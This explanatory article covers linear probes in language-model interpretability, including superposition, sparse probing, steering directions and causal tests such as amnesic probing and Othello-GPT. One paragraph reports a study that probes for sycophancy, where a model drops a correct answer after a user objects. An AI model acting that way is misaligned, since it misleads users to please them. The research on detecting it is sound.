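# Using linear probes to find features in language models that are not aligned with neurons

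## What did Nanda ask, and what is a feature that is not aligned with a neuron?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input. For a language model, the property might be that the text is in French or that the current word is a verb. Probes are a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks. One advantage over inspecting neurons one at a time is that a probe can combine many neurons, so it can pick up information that no single neuron carries cleanly.

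Around the turn of 2023, Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher and later at Google DeepMind, published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts mainly for people entering the field. In the last post, about the features that language models learn, he suggested training linear probes for a long list of properties, from dates to Python comments. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* index dates that post to 19 January 2023.

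Nanda's probing problems are about reading features out of a model. That is a smaller achievement than showing that the model uses those features, and neither amounts to discovering a feature that nobody had thought to look for.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

GPT-type models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The residual stream connects these layers and is a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

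Inside an MLP layer, one matrix maps the residual stream vector r to a longer list of numbers, an activation function bends each of those numbers, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. A neuron, in Nanda's usage, is one of the numbers in the middle, taken after the activation function. It contributes

w_out × Act(w_in · r)

to the layer's output, where w_in and w_out are vectors that the model learned in training. So each neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and adds a multiple of another. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, by Nanda's count, and he thought the field understood them poorly.

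A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions in activation space, so each feature has its own vector, and the activations contain more of that vector when the feature is stronger. Nanda worked from this hypothesis and acknowledged that it was a guess.

Interpretability would be much easier if every feature's direction matched a single neuron, because researchers could then label the neurons one by one. There is some reason to expect this alignment, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Features that share a neuron therefore interfere with each other's computation, and a feature with its own neuron avoids this. A coordinate system is called a privileged basis when a nonlinearity makes its individual coordinates likely to be meaningful. There is much less reason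 to expect one in the residual stream, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which can pick out any direction as easily as a coordinate axis.

Superposition makes features less likely to align with neurons. A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap and interfere. Nanda's simplest argument that this must happen concerns GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its residual stream has 768 dimensions, yet the model can still tell the tokens apart. In this example, the model compresses features it already has. Superposition among neurons would mean that the model *computes* more features than it has neurons. Nanda wrote that he was far more confused about this second case, but thought it was more important.

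Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* presents the hypothesis that superposition helps explain this, and Nanda's post gives an example of such a neuron. Researchers studying BERT, an earlier language model, found a neuron that seemed to have a single meaning in any one collection of text. Its top examples were about song lyrics in trivia questions, historical events in Wikipedia, and taking objects out of containers in books. Nanda's interpretation was that several feature directions each have a sizeable component along that neuron, and that the top examples from each collection show only the largest one that occurs there.

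### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model stores two features in them. Feature A, at strength 1, writes (0.6, 0.8), adding 0.6 to neuron 1 and 0.8 to neuron 2. Feature B, at the same strength, writes (0.8, 0.6). Someone checking each neuron for A would choose neuron 2, which has an activation of 0.8 when only A is present and 0.6 when only B is present.

That works until B appears at double strength. B then adds (1.6, 1.2), so the value of neuron 2 is 1.2, higher than it was for A. Any threshold low enough to detect A also detects the stronger B, so no threshold on this neuron isolates A. A narrow band around 0.8 would fail too, because B at four thirds of its normal strength gives exactly 0.8. Neuron 1 is worse, since at equal strength it responds more to B than to A.

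A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where x is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Normally training sets w and b from labelled examples, but here simple algebra gives the weights. We want w · x to be 1 for A and 0 for B, and the solution is w = (−15/7, 20/7):

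- For A: −15/7 × 0.6 + 20/7 × 0.8 = −9/7 + 16/7 = 1
- For B: −15/7 × 0.8 + 20/7 × 0.6 = −12/7 + 12/7 = 0

B contributes zero to w · x, so w · x equals the strength of A however strong B is. Multiplying the weights by 10 and setting b to −5 moves the probe's probabilities close to 0 or 1, giving about 0.993 for A alone and 0.007 for B alone.

The direction that reads A is about 74 degrees from the direction that writes it. A writes along (0.6, 0.8), while the probe puts a negative weight on neuron 1 because it has to ignore B as well as respond to A. B's direction is only 16 degrees from A's, so a probe that pointed along A would score 1 for A and 0.96 for B.

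One quick way to get a direction for feature A is to average the activations on texts with the feature, average them on texts without it, and subtract. If B is equally common in both sets, it cancels, leaving the direction along which the model writes A. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, instead fits the direction that best separates the two sets. *StefanHex's Shortform* notes that the two methods give different directions even when the features are uncorrelated. This difference matters a good deal when researchers try to change a model's behaviour using a probe's direction.

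Ignoring B also amplifies noise. The weight vector is about 3.6 times as long as A's own vector, so random noise in the neurons comes out 3.6 times as large as it would along A. On noisy data, a trained probe will usually respond slightly to B because this reduces the noise in its output.

The example so far has no superposition, because two features fit into two neurons. Adding a third feature, C, that writes (1, 0) changes this. The same probe scores C alone at about −2.1, which is correctly low because A is absent. But it scores A and C together at about −1.1, so it misses A. No other weights give exact readings either, because two weights cannot satisfy three independent conditions.

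Nanda's post on superposition, from 3 January 2023, distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present without the other, and simultaneous interference occurs when both are present. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of cases, alternating interference happens about 2% of the time and simultaneous interference 0.01% of the time. A model that handles only alternating interference therefore loses very little, which is why superposition makes most sense for rare features.

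### The probing problems

Problem 9.35 in Nanda's list is to train linear probes for any of the features listed before it. These include basic syntax (the end of a sentence, a year, a phone number), grammatical roles such as subject and object, and proper nouns from cities to monarchs. The Python entries include the different uses of a comma, which can separate the items of a list, a dictionary or a tuple. Other entries cover LaTeX, HTML tags, and the word "die" in Dutch, German and Afrikaans.

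Nanda was most interested in features that a program can check automatically. This makes probing much easier, because a probe needs labels. A regular expression can find dates, the language-processing library spaCy can tag parts of speech, and a compiler can parse code. For other features, he suggested asking GPT-3 for labels.

The next three problems ask *where* in the model a feature is readable:

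| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| 9.36 | How does recovery from the residual stream compare with recovery from MLP outputs and attention outputs, and are some features recoverable from only some of these? |
| 9.37 | Are there features that a probe can recover only from certain MLP layers? |
| 9.38 | Are some features much easier to recover from the residual stream in early layers than in later ones? |

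A layer's output shows what that layer added, while the residual stream mixes everything that earlier layers wrote. For the feature "this token is in a newspaper headline", Nanda thought it plausible that a neuron detects only the start of the headline and an attention head then copies the information to the later tokens. If so, a probe might find the feature at those later tokens in the attention output before any MLP output.

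The answers can also mislead because, as Nanda noted, the neurons representing one feature need not be in the same layer. A feature represented by five neurons in layer 13 could instead be represented by two in layer 13 and three in layer 14, provided that only later layers use the result. A probe on one layer's output would then capture only part of the feature and might perform badly for that reason alone.

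For 9.38, Nanda gives two reasons why a feature might fade. Some neurons may do memory management, deleting information from the residual stream once later layers no longer need it. Such a neuron would have an output vector pointing roughly opposite to its input vector. The stream also grows in size from layer to layer, so a feature that isn't refreshed makes up a shrinking share of it.

Nanda rated all four problems B–C. In his scheme, an A problem takes a prepared beginner a few days to two weeks, a B problem is a substantial project of at least several weeks, and a C problem is harder or fuzzier and could fill a two- to three-month internship. A range means the problem has an easy version and a hard one, or a lot of room to go deeper. Most of the problems about browsing neurons for a recognisable pattern got an A. Jay Bailey's companion spreadsheet numbers the four probing problems one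 higher, 9.36 to 9.39, and lists each as a C.

The superposition post includes a closely related problem, 4.35, rated C–D. The task is to find a probe that detects a simple feature, such as "is a number", in the MLP activations of a one-layer model, then work out how few neurons the probe needs and how confident one can be that it has found how the model represents the feature. Four months later, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) investigated on a much larger scale how few neurons a probe needs.

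Nanda's advice accompanying the problems is mostly about how to avoid fooling oneself. He recommended using a probe to check that a feature is present before looking for its neuron, and keeping a held-out test set. A probe on GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, so success on the training data is little evidence that the feature is present.

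He also suggested shuffling the labels and training a new probe. This probe should do no better than chance on the test set, and if it does, something is wrong with the experiment. Last, he proposed comparing the original probe with the best candidate neuron. The feature is close to neuron-aligned if the neuron detects it about as well as the probe does, but not if the probe does far better.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. Nanda admitted he did not know how to tell whether a model has not yet computed a feature or has computed it and stored it in some form other than a direction.

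Nanda was more excited about looking for neurons than about probing, even though he accepted that many features do not line up with single neurons. A probe can find only features that the researcher has already predicted and labelled, whereas someone browsing neurons and the texts that activate them can come across a feature that nobody expected. But browsing favours features that are aligned with neurons. Both methods therefore miss features that are unexpected and spread over many neurons, which could be most of the features in a model with a lot of superposition.

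The list does contain one idea for this gap. Problem 9.59 is to run dimensionality reduction over neuron activations and check whether the resulting directions make sense. But the list doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, which soon became the dominant method for this kind of work. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large learned set. An interim report on the method had appeared on LessWrong on 13 December 2022, about two weeks before Nanda's sequence began.

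On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that the sequence was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. As an example, he noted that it left out sparse autoencoders. He hoped to write a second version one day. The closest thing to one is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored. Soon afterwards, in March 2025, Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

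## How do probes find features, and are those features spread over many neurons?

A linear probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the choice of examples largely determines which feature it finds. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the positive examples are politicians' names and the negative examples are other people's names, the probe could learn a direction for political content in general, which also responds to "The Democratic Party", rather than one specific to politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe could learn a direction for people in general, because few random tokens are people's names.

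The remedy is to include near misses, though researchers can include only the ones they think of. For the compound word "social security", the researchers collected 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" plus a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word plus "security". A probe that recognises only one of the two words fails on this data.

### From labelled text to a score

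Many features describe a stretch of text, such as a Python comment or a French document, but a transformer has separate activations at every token. Sampling tokens at random from the stretch works if the relevant neurons respond throughout it. If they respond only at certain tokens, researchers can average each neuron's activations over the stretch or take the maximum. Both methods lose information about which tokens the neuron responded to. For example, a neuron that responds only to French nouns also has a high average on French text, so it looks like a neuron for French. Gurnee and colleagues used averages to find language neurons, then recorded those neurons on every token to rule this out.

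Training is the routine part. They fitted a logistic regression for each feature and layer, weighted the examples so that positives and negatives counted equally, and scored the result on a separate test set. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really have the feature, and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

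Suppose 200 of 1,000 test tokens are verbs, and a probe flags 250 tokens, 180 of which are verbs. Its precision is 0.72, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.8. Its accuracy is 91%, but a probe that never flagged anything would get 80%.

Precision and recall are also useful separately. In the largest model they studied, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons that didn't match standard grammatical categories. One had high recall and low precision for passive verbs, because it responded to every passive verb but also to adjacent prepositions and some other participles. The other had high precision and low recall for verbs, because it responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

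A high F1 can still mislead if the feature is much rarer in ordinary text than in the test set. The probe in the example wrongly flags 70 of the 800 tokens that aren't verbs. If it made errors at that rate on a feature that occurs once in 1,000 tokens, about 99% of its flags would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

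### Limiting a probe to k neurons

Sparse probing extends Nanda's comparison of a full probe with the best single neuron by limiting the probe to k neurons and varying k. If performance keeps improving as k grows, the information is spread over many neurons.

It makes sense to ask how many MLP neurons a feature is spread over, but not how many coordinates of the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so that number depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

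The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 of them, which makes about 730 billion possible sets of three. The paper's main methods were:

- **Mean difference:** compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature, and keep the k neurons with the largest gaps.
- **Adaptive thresholding:** train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on these, and repeat with fewer each time.
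- **Optimal sparse probing:** search for the best set with an algorithm that tightens a bound on how well any set could do, until the best set so far reaches the bound.

The third method's guarantee of optimality is limited because, to save time, the researchers gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer and stopped it after a minute. It often used the full minute. The table gives average F1 scores across models and features, using the best layer for each. It also includes a method that keeps the neurons with the largest weights in a single regularised probe.

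| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest probe weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The crude method works almost as well as the one that needs more compute. On average, the best single neuron also achieves most of the score that eight neurons do, since adding seven more raises it by only 0.06 to 0.09. But eight random neurons reach 0.755, so many neurons carry a little information about many features. A moderately good score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is dedicated to the feature.

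### Compound words, languages and falsehoods

Gurnee and colleagues applied these methods to seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models made by the research group EleutherAI. They probed for over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, LaTeX and facts about people. There are large differences between these features that the averages don't show.

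For the 21 compound words, many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors on the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Several such neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them can identify alone. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and 1.5 on various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Each neuron is then more active on some other phrases than on "social security", but the sum of the three activations is 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else. This works particularly well for two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so activations from two different phrases never add together.

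The researchers found that three polysemantic neurons from one layer of Pythia 1B, when added together, separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons found in a real language model.

This counts as superposition only if the model has more features than neurons. Nobody counted the features, but the researchers argue that there are an enormous number of phrases, names and facts worth recognising. GPT-3, for example, probably has information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are roughly 5 million. It also matters that the directions of individual neurons are meaningful. To test this, the researchers compared how well the best individual neurons and the best random mixtures of neurons predicted compound words, and the individual neurons did better.

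The model's weights provide a further clue. Suppose n features, only one of which can be present at a time, sit evenly around a circle of radius α in two dimensions. To read one, take the dot product with its vector, add a bias b, and replace negative results with zero. This gives exactly 1 for the right feature and 0 for every other if

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With five features, α² is about 1.4 and b is about −0.4, while with 20 features, α² is about 20.4 and b is about −19.4. Packing in more features therefore takes larger weights and more negative biases. The Pythia models have this combination mostly in the first quarter of their layers, but the paper acknowledges that something other than superposition could cause it.

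By contrast, for features of a whole context, such as French text, Go code or US patents, the researchers found single neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active almost only in the right context. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Context features may get their own neurons because they are present for long stretches alongside many other features, so sharing a neuron with them would cause constant interference.

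Setting a French neuron to zero in the 70M model raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) on French text by 8%. In the 6.9B model, the increase was only 0.2%. Loss in other contexts was nearly unaffected. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably many of its other neurons also help with French. So a neuron can be dedicated to a feature even when other neurons also contribute to it.

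It is also very hard to prove that such a neuron has no other meaning, because a rare enough second meaning would not show up in random samples. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, though this is arguably the same feature.

Sparse probing failed for false factual statements. The probes did poorly with few neurons and kept improving until they used about 1,024, when they reached 90% accuracy. The authors interpret these probes as detecting some pattern of confusion at an unexpected completion, rather than falsehood itself.

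On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a feature in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people. But the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some of the simplest text features took fewer neurons in the smallest model. One explanation is that a large model splits a feature up. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the large model, even though each has a clearer meaning.

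### Superposition or composition?

Splitting is one version of the main confound in sparse probing. When a probe detects a feature poorly from one neuron but well from several, the feature might be in superposition, or it might be made of simpler features that each have their own neuron.

If a model has one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on, a probe for athletes needs all of them because "athlete" is the union of these categories. Researchers can detect this by checking which neurons are active together, since each athlete should activate only one. When Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons of this kind, most responded to anything about a particular sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

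Intersections of features are harder to distinguish from superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer. All three would be active together, just as in superposition, and a probe would do badly with one neuron and well with three. Telling this kind of composition from superposition requires examining each neuron on a wide range of text. The "social security" neurons respond to long lists of unrelated phrases, which fits superposition much better than composition. Nobody has done this for most features in the study, so the number of neurons a probe needs is not a measure of superposition.

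The same problem affects ordinary probes. If a model has one direction for red things and another for triangles, a probe trained to detect red triangles can succeed by adding the two, even if the model has no separate direction for red triangles.

### Are neurons a better basis than they seemed?

Sparse probing measures how many neurons are needed to read a feature, while Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many are needed to produce a behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for what a model does on a task, and compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents.

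Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The score m is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

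where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, roughly 200 were enough to come close to both, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs, which have no privileged basis. Earlier work had compared SAEs with those outputs, which made neurons look much worse than they are. A better method of estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

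This is good evidence that neurons are a useful basis for explaining behaviour, but it doesn't show that each feature has its own neuron. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Such a neuron can work well in a circuit for templated English sentences because the other inputs it responds to never appear there. Sparse probing of the same neuron on more varied text could easily show that it is polysemantic.

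The paper's case study also found concepts spread over small groups of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. But across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

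### Where in the model is a feature readable?

Nanda asks which component to probe. Probing the residual stream should usually work about as well as probing any single layer's output, because what a layer adds to the stream stays there unless later layers cancel or obscure it.

The few direct comparisons mostly fit this. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) probed for cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. In Gemma 3 4B, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLP layers. When they probed attention heads one at a time, only a small number, mostly in middle layers, had high accuracy. The examples include the model's second answer, in which it either apologizes or politely stands by its first answer, so the probes may partly be detecting wording.

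Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on attention outputs and 89% on the residual stream, a difference that means little with only ten harmful prompts per category. On unfamiliar data, accuracy was 65% on attention outputs and 60% on the residual stream, so the residual stream isn't always the best place to probe.

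The more interesting half of Nanda's question was whether some features are readable from only one component, and neither study found such a feature. No one seems to have compared all three components across anything like the range of features on the list. Whether some features are readable only from certain MLP layers is open for the same reason.

There is better evidence on whether features fade with depth, and the identity of the current word clearly can. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that linear probes identify a word's dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers of English models, and that accuracy then falls with depth, from 95% to 25% for Turkish. Grammatical inflection, such as tense or number, stays readable throughout, at about 90–100% accuracy in English. The decline in word identity isn't always steady. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large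 Language Models* (2026), token identity is hardest to read in the middle layers, becomes somewhat easier later, and then gets harder again near the end.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes a more specific kind of fading in two Llama models. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens, probes lose the ability to identify either that token or the ones before it. This fits well with the compound-word neurons, since a model that has combined the parts of a name into one feature may have little need to keep the separate parts.

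A feature can also seem to fade because its direction has changed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that concept directions in the residual stream rotate substantially over several layers before settling. A vector that one layer writes doesn't rotate by itself, so later layers must be adding to it or partly cancelling it. A probe trained on a layer before the rotation may fail on later layers even though the feature is still there, so testing whether a feature has faded requires training a new probe at each layer.

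## Does the model use the direction that a probe finds?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of a direction with the activations, and they can change a feature by adding a direction to the activations. Probes find directions for measuring features, and these can work poorly for changing them.

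### Measuring a feature and changing it

In the two-neuron example, feature A writes (0.6, 0.8), feature B writes (0.8, 0.6), and the probe for A has the weights (−15/7, 20/7). Adding A's own vector to the activations raises A by 1 and leaves B alone. Moving along the probe's weights until its reading rises by 1 means adding (−0.168, 0.224), which is a mixture of the two features:

(−0.168, 0.224) = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6)

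This step raises A by 1 but lowers B by 0.96. It is only 0.28 long, compared with 1 for A's own vector, because the probe's weights point in the direction that changes the probe's output fastest. But any later layer that uses B now gets a very different input.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes how the two kinds of direction are related in a model's last layer. There the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)).

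They define a concept such as male/female by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, like "king" and "queen". If the concept is linear, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point along one direction, g. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), so the dot product of λ with g measures the concept, as a linear probe would.

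Changing the concept takes a direction l for which

- l · g is positive, and
- l · g′ = 0 for the measuring direction g′ of every concept that can vary independently, such as English/French.

Adding l to λ then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the odds of a French word over its English translation. In the two-neuron example, A's own vector passes the second test because its dot product with B's probe weights, (20/7, −15/7), is zero. The probe weights for A fail the test because their dot product with B's probe weights is about −12.

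If independent concepts are uncorrelated across the words of the vocabulary, the direction l that changes a concept can be calculated from the direction g that measures it: l = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The two would be the same if the word vectors were spread equally in all directions.

In Llama 2 7B, word pairs shared a direction for 26 of the 27 concepts tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the calculated male/female direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

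The theory covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whereas most probing uses earlier layers. They also note that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, which weakens one piece of evidence, the finding that independent concepts had nearly perpendicular directions.

Researchers often steer models by adding a probe's weights directly to the activations. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation vector λ into an average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's next-word probabilities. It then adds the probe's weights to that average and converts the result back. They prove that, under certain conditions, this moves the probe's output to a given value while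 changing everything else about the next-word prediction as little as possible. When they steered Gemma 3 4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", adding the weights directly also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely along the way, and dual steering avoided this. Dual steering also applies only where a model turns vectors into probabilities.

### Is the hypothesis a single claim?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another. Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when the activations are rescaled. Suppose we doubled neuron 1's output and halved the weights that later layers apply to it. The model would compute the same function, but the first entry of A's own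 vector would double and the first entry of the probe's weights would halve, which would change the 74-degree angle between them. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activations.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two other members of the family. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activations gives its strength to within a small error ε. They ask how many neurons a layer needs in order to store m features when at most k of them are present at once. Ignoring constants, the answers are:

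| Method of reading the features | Neurons that suffice | Neurons required |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear probes only | k² log m | (k² / log k) × log(m/k) |

The upper bound for linear probes comes from limiting interference. If every probe responds to every other feature with strength below ε/k, then k features together cause an error below ε. Random vectors in enough dimensions meet this condition.

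Whether features are read linearly or non-linearly, their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so there is room for a great deal of superposition. But doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the number of neurons needed for linear reading, and only about doubles the number needed for non-linear reading. A model could therefore store a feature as a direction that no linear probe can read accurately. This is a possible reason for a probe to fail besides the two that Nanda considered.

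Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. A circle suits this because it places Sunday next to Monday, which a single line from Monday to Sunday can't do. Linear probes for individual days could still work perfectly without revealing the circle, since a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six.

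Engels and colleagues also thought the circle represented time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activations around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

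Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The circles count against the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, because finding one feature in one model that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that other features are, in that model or in others.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe with enough capacity can learn to compute a feature that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, called a control task. For parts of speech, they gave each word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They then calculated

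selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large non-linear probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, and a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points, compared with 5 for the non-linear probe, so its success is much better evidence about the model. This check is stricter than Nanda's suggestion of shuffling the labels. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to the test set, whereas a probe that memorises words can do well on a control task even in new sentences.

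Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 to the preference for simple probes. They argued that a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations contain about a feature, so researchers who want to measure that information should use the best probe they can train. They also pointed out that activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, since the model computes them from the sentence.

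This is correct, but interpretability researchers rarely want to know the total amount of information. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so it can pick up a linearly readable feature in one step. A linear probe tests for roughly that kind of availability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note a problem with very flexible methods in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever algorithm the researcher has in mind.

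### Is the information used?

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models learn to encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. In their synthetic tests, probes recovered a property well above chance even though it varied at random and was unrelated to the right answer.

The obvious response is to remove the information and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. They train a probe with weights w and subtract the part of the activations h that lies along w:

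h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

Removing the probe's direction from an activation leaves a vector h̃ whose dot product with the probe is always zero. Because another direction may carry the same information, researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes can no longer recover the information. If the model then does worse at its task, that is evidence that it was using the information.

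If removing the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still have been using it, with a redundant copy elsewhere taking over. A change in behaviour can also mislead. In the two-neuron example, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) when only A is present, and removing the probe's direction leaves (0.768, 0.576), which is B's vector scaled by 0.96. The removal has turned A into B. A model that used B and ignored A would therefore change its behaviour, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it used A. Checking how the removal affects other features guards against this mistake, at least for the features the researcher thinks of.

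Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead chooses a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. DAS runs the model on the first sentence, but replaces the component of its activations along a candidate direction with the component from the second. If the direction carries the feature, the model should now predict the verb that fits the second sentence. DAS adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make this happen as reliably as possible.

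Arora, Jurafsky and Potts compared DAS with linear probes and other methods in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark built from tests of grammar. They used Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and DAS was the best at changing the models' behaviour. This is expected because DAS trains on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while a probe trains only on labels. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can produce the desired behaviour through pathways outside the model's usual mechanism. DAS has more opportunity to find such pathways because it optimises for the effect.

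### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe's directions passing a causal test comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could read the position of the discs from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

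*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that earlier linear probes did poorly because of their labels. Those probes classified each square as black, white or empty, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction corresponds to colour. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 91% accurate in the first layer and 99.6% in the seventh, while those trained with colour labels never exceeded 75%.

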